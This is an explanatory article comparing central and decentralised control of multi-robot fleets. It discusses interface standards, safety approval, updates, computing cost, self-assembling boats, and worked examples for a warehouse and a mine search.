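Before the VDA 5050 interface, a single controller could not run robots from different manufacturers, according to Fraunhofer IML's *Saying Goodbye to Communication Problems*. This was a particular nuisance for car makers, who often use vehicles from several suppliers. KIT, the German university that leads the technical work on VDA 5050, lists independence from a single supplier among the interface's main attractions.

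A common interface helps central control first, because each robot only has to understand one controller, whereas robots that coordinate directly must understand each other's messages. This is difficult when the messages are learned, as in Koirala and Campbell's study, because a robot from another manufacturer couldn't interpret them without training alongside the others or running the same network.

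Messages with fixed meanings, such as a position or a planned path, avoid this problem. An international standard for them, ISO 21423, appeared in October 2026. It covers communication between two or more robots, fleet managers and other machines, including lifts and automatic doors (ISO, 2026). That would include a message sent directly from a robot to a lift, so the standard may also be useful to fleets with less central control.

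### Data and safety approval

A central learner needs the robots' recordings, and a factory may not want images of its products to leave the site. Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026) suggests that US restrictions on foreign robots could also speed up a move to AI that runs locally. It reports that in July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission added advanced robots made abroad to its list of unacceptable security risks, which prevents new models from getting the approval they generally need for sale in the United States. The measure broadly targets mobile robots that can collect detailed information about their surroundings.

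However, a server inside the factory can control the whole fleet without sending data outside, so running AI locally doesn't require robots to decide separately. Restrictions on data are a stronger argument against pooling recordings from several customers than against central control. Robots at different sites could exchange trained policies instead of recordings, though a network can retain traces of its training data.

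Safety approval raises a different problem, because neither VDA 5050 nor ISO 21423 contains safety requirements. VDA 5050 specifies that orders are sent on a "best effort" basis, with no guarantee of delivery. A robot therefore can't depend on these messages to avoid hitting someone, and it needs its own sensors and a way to stop, regardless of what plans its route.

If that safety system works independently of the route planner, an assessor can examine it separately. A learned policy then affects where the robot tries to go but can't override the stop. Without this separation, every policy change might require a new assessment, and a robot that keeps learning at work changes its policy continually.

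Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) describes an American standard, ANSI/A3 R15.08-3-2026, that covers operators' responsibilities for day-to-day safety. Operators can meet these responsibilities more easily if they know which software each robot is running.

### Updates and accidents

With a central controller, an operator updates one program and can restore the old version in one step. But the new version directs every robot at once, so a mistake affects the whole fleet. When each robot runs its own policy, the operator can try a new version on ten robots out of 500. For a while, though, robots running different versions have to work together and may not cooperate well, and robots that are switched off or out of range miss the update.

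VDA 5050 handles a small version of this problem. Only the controller may change the zones. Each set of zones has its own identifier, and a changed set needs a new one. A new set stays inactive on the robot until the controller activates it. If the new zones cause jams, the controller can reactivate the old set, provided the robot still has it.

Peer-communicating learners are much harder to restore to an earlier state. If 100 robots each update their policy once an hour, they produce 2,400 policies a day. If each policy is about 6 gigabytes, the size of the network in CHORUS, saving them all would take about 14 terabytes a day. An operator could instead save each robot's policy once a day, but restoring those copies could lose up to a day's learning.

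Those stored policies might also be needed after an accident. If two robots collide in a coordinated replanning zone and the controller has kept its messages, an investigator can check whether it approved conflicting paths or whether one robot left its approved path. If the robots had coordinated directly with each other, the investigator would need both robots' logs, a way to match their clocks, and the exact policy each was running at the time, and a fire could have destroyed one of the logs.

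Even clear records don't settle who has to pay. VDA expressly leaves open how operators, integrators, robot manufacturers and fleet controller suppliers divide their responsibilities, so these parties have to agree on the division in their contracts.

### The cost of a computer on every robot

Simple local rules need very little computing power. The ten boats cost about €300 each and ran on a Raspberry Pi 2, a cheap computer the size of a bank card. Policies that use billions of parameters to interpret camera images need a much more expensive processor, which also drains the battery faster.

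A shared server can reduce this cost because robots don't all need a decision at the same moment. In two of the CHORUS tasks, each robot needed one decision every 1.3 seconds. If each decision took 50 milliseconds to compute, a robot's own processor would be idle about 96% of the time, and one server processor could in principle serve 26 robots. Each robot would still choose its actions from its own observations, as the 96 phone-packing robots did through their data centre.

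This saving makes the robots dependent on the connection. A robot that has to keep working without one needs the processor on board, even if the processor is idle most of the time.

### Central positions for self-steering boats

FloatForm is a recent physical example of central assignment with local collision avoidance. Wang, Hagemann and colleagues built its eight square boats, each 21 centimetres wide, which join into floating structures (*Self-Reconfiguring Modular Robotic Boats*, 2025). The work appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2026 (Nandi, *Bio-Inspired Miniature Robot Boats Use Hybrid Control to Form Reconfigurable Aquatic Swarms*, 2026).

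The boats assemble in the following steps:

1. Every boat receives the outline of the target shape, which is deliberately too large at first.
2. Each boat steers itself towards the shape and away from its neighbours. The outline shrinks as the boats gather.
3. A central program gives each boat an exact position in the structure.
4. The boats steer themselves to these positions, again keeping their distance from each other.
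5. Magnets lock neighbouring boats together.

Only the third step needs the central program, which uses a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm to find the assignment that minimises a total such as distance travelled. Suppose boat A is 1 metre from the first position and 1.2 metres from the second, while boat B is 1.2 metres from the first and 3 metres from the second. If A takes its nearest position, B has to travel 3 metres, for a total of 4 metres. Sending A to the second position and B to the first reduces the total to 2.4 metres, but neither boat could find this solution from its own distances alone.

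The calculation is also fast enough that a central program making one such decision per structure is unlikely to delay the fleet. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of boats, so 1,000 boats would take on the order of a billion basic steps, or a few seconds on an ordinary computer.

The boats completed their task without human help in 90% of trials with four boats and 70% with eight. With ten trials for each group, the difference could easily be chance. Some decline would be expected anyway, because if each boat succeeds independently and four succeed together 90% of the time, eight will do so 81% of the time (0.9²).

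The researchers expect the design to work for larger groups without much extra communication or computing. That is plausible for the steering, but reliability may limit group size more. By the same formula, 32 boats would succeed only 43% of the time, unless the central program could detect and correct a failed boat. The trials took place in a 4 by 2.7 metre pool, where the boats found their positions using four fixed beacons at the corners. On open water they would need another source of accurate positions and would have to cope with waves and currents.

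### Leaders that robots can replace

Zhu and colleagues let a swarm create its own central controllers. Every robot starts as the leader of a group of one. When two groups meet, one leader can give up its role and join the other group. This forms a hierarchy in which each robot accepts instructions from one robot above it, and sensor information travels up to the leader, called the "brain".

Each robot communicates only with the robots directly above and below it in the hierarchy, so adding members elsewhere doesn't make its links harder to maintain. But messages take longer to cross a larger group. If each robot supervises three others, a group of 250 needs five levels below the leader. With a delay of 0.1 seconds per link, a report from the lowest level and its reply take one second in total. A robot that meets a small obstacle can therefore briefly deviate from its instructions to avoid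 it on its own.

If the leader fails, the nearest robot takes over and continues with the same goals. This removes the single point of failure, at least when a leader stops communicating. A leader that keeps sending bad instructions is harder to handle, because its followers would have to detect the errors. A group can also split into parts that work independently and merge again later.

The researchers demonstrated the method with small wheeled robots and quadcopters, and simulated groups of up to 250. The physical robots had no external positioning system, and two robots could communicate only if one was in the other's field of view. All of them ran the same hand-written program. The experiments therefore support a flexible way of dividing decisions, but don't test whether robots could learn to organise themselves this way.

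### Choosing for a warehouse

A warehouse might have 500 robots from three manufacturers, a complete map and good radio coverage in every aisle. If each robot reports 2 kilobytes per second, the total is 8 megabits per second, which the network can carry. Central planners have routed much larger simulated fleets in the time available. Robots from the three manufacturers can share an interface such as VDA 5050, but probably not a set of learned messages.

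Central assignment and routing are the sensible choice here. Each robot should still have its own obstacle sensors, an emergency stop, and a rule for what to do when it loses contact. Because radio gaps are short, the controller can release routes a few metres at a time, which leaves the rest of the floor free. A standby server should have its own power supply and, ideally, an earlier version of the software.

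The operator can train any learned parts centrally from all 500 robots' data, then test a new version in simulation and on one floor at night. Poor coverage in one hall is no reason to decentralise the whole building, because the robots there could use a local right-of-way rule while the controller limits how many enter.

### Choosing for an underground search

If six robots were searching a collapsed mine for survivors and radio reached 50 metres along a tunnel, a central controller at the entrance could keep in touch with robots farther in only through a chain of other robots relaying messages. All six in a line would reach 300 metres, but five would be serving as relays and only one would be exploring.

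If the robots explore out of contact instead, they can search six branches at once, but they have to drive back into radio range to report what they find. A robot that finds a survivor 600 metres in has to return 550 metres to get within range of the entrance, which takes about 18 minutes. Leaving two robots as relays, at 50 and 100 metres, would extend the range to 150 metres and shorten that trip by just over three minutes, but it would also remove a third of the searchers. Relays are more useful if the robots can drop small radio units as they go and carry on searching.

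This team needs decentralised execution, with enough computing on every robot to build a map, choose a branch and get back without help. Some central planning is still useful. Before the robots enter, a person or program can assign the first branches and set times and places to meet. When several robots meet at a junction, one can act as a temporary leader, combine their maps and divide the unexplored tunnels among them. The robots also need to know in advance how long to wait for one that misses a meeting and whether to look for it.

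The robots have little opportunity to learn new policies during the search, since each may see only a few hundred metres of tunnel and can risk few mistakes. Their developers can train them centrally beforehand, in simulation and with recordings from earlier searches, and should include cases where robots fail to return. During the mission, the robots should exchange maps but keep their policies fixed, so that a rescue team could predict how a robot that has lost contact will behave and where it is likely to be waiting.
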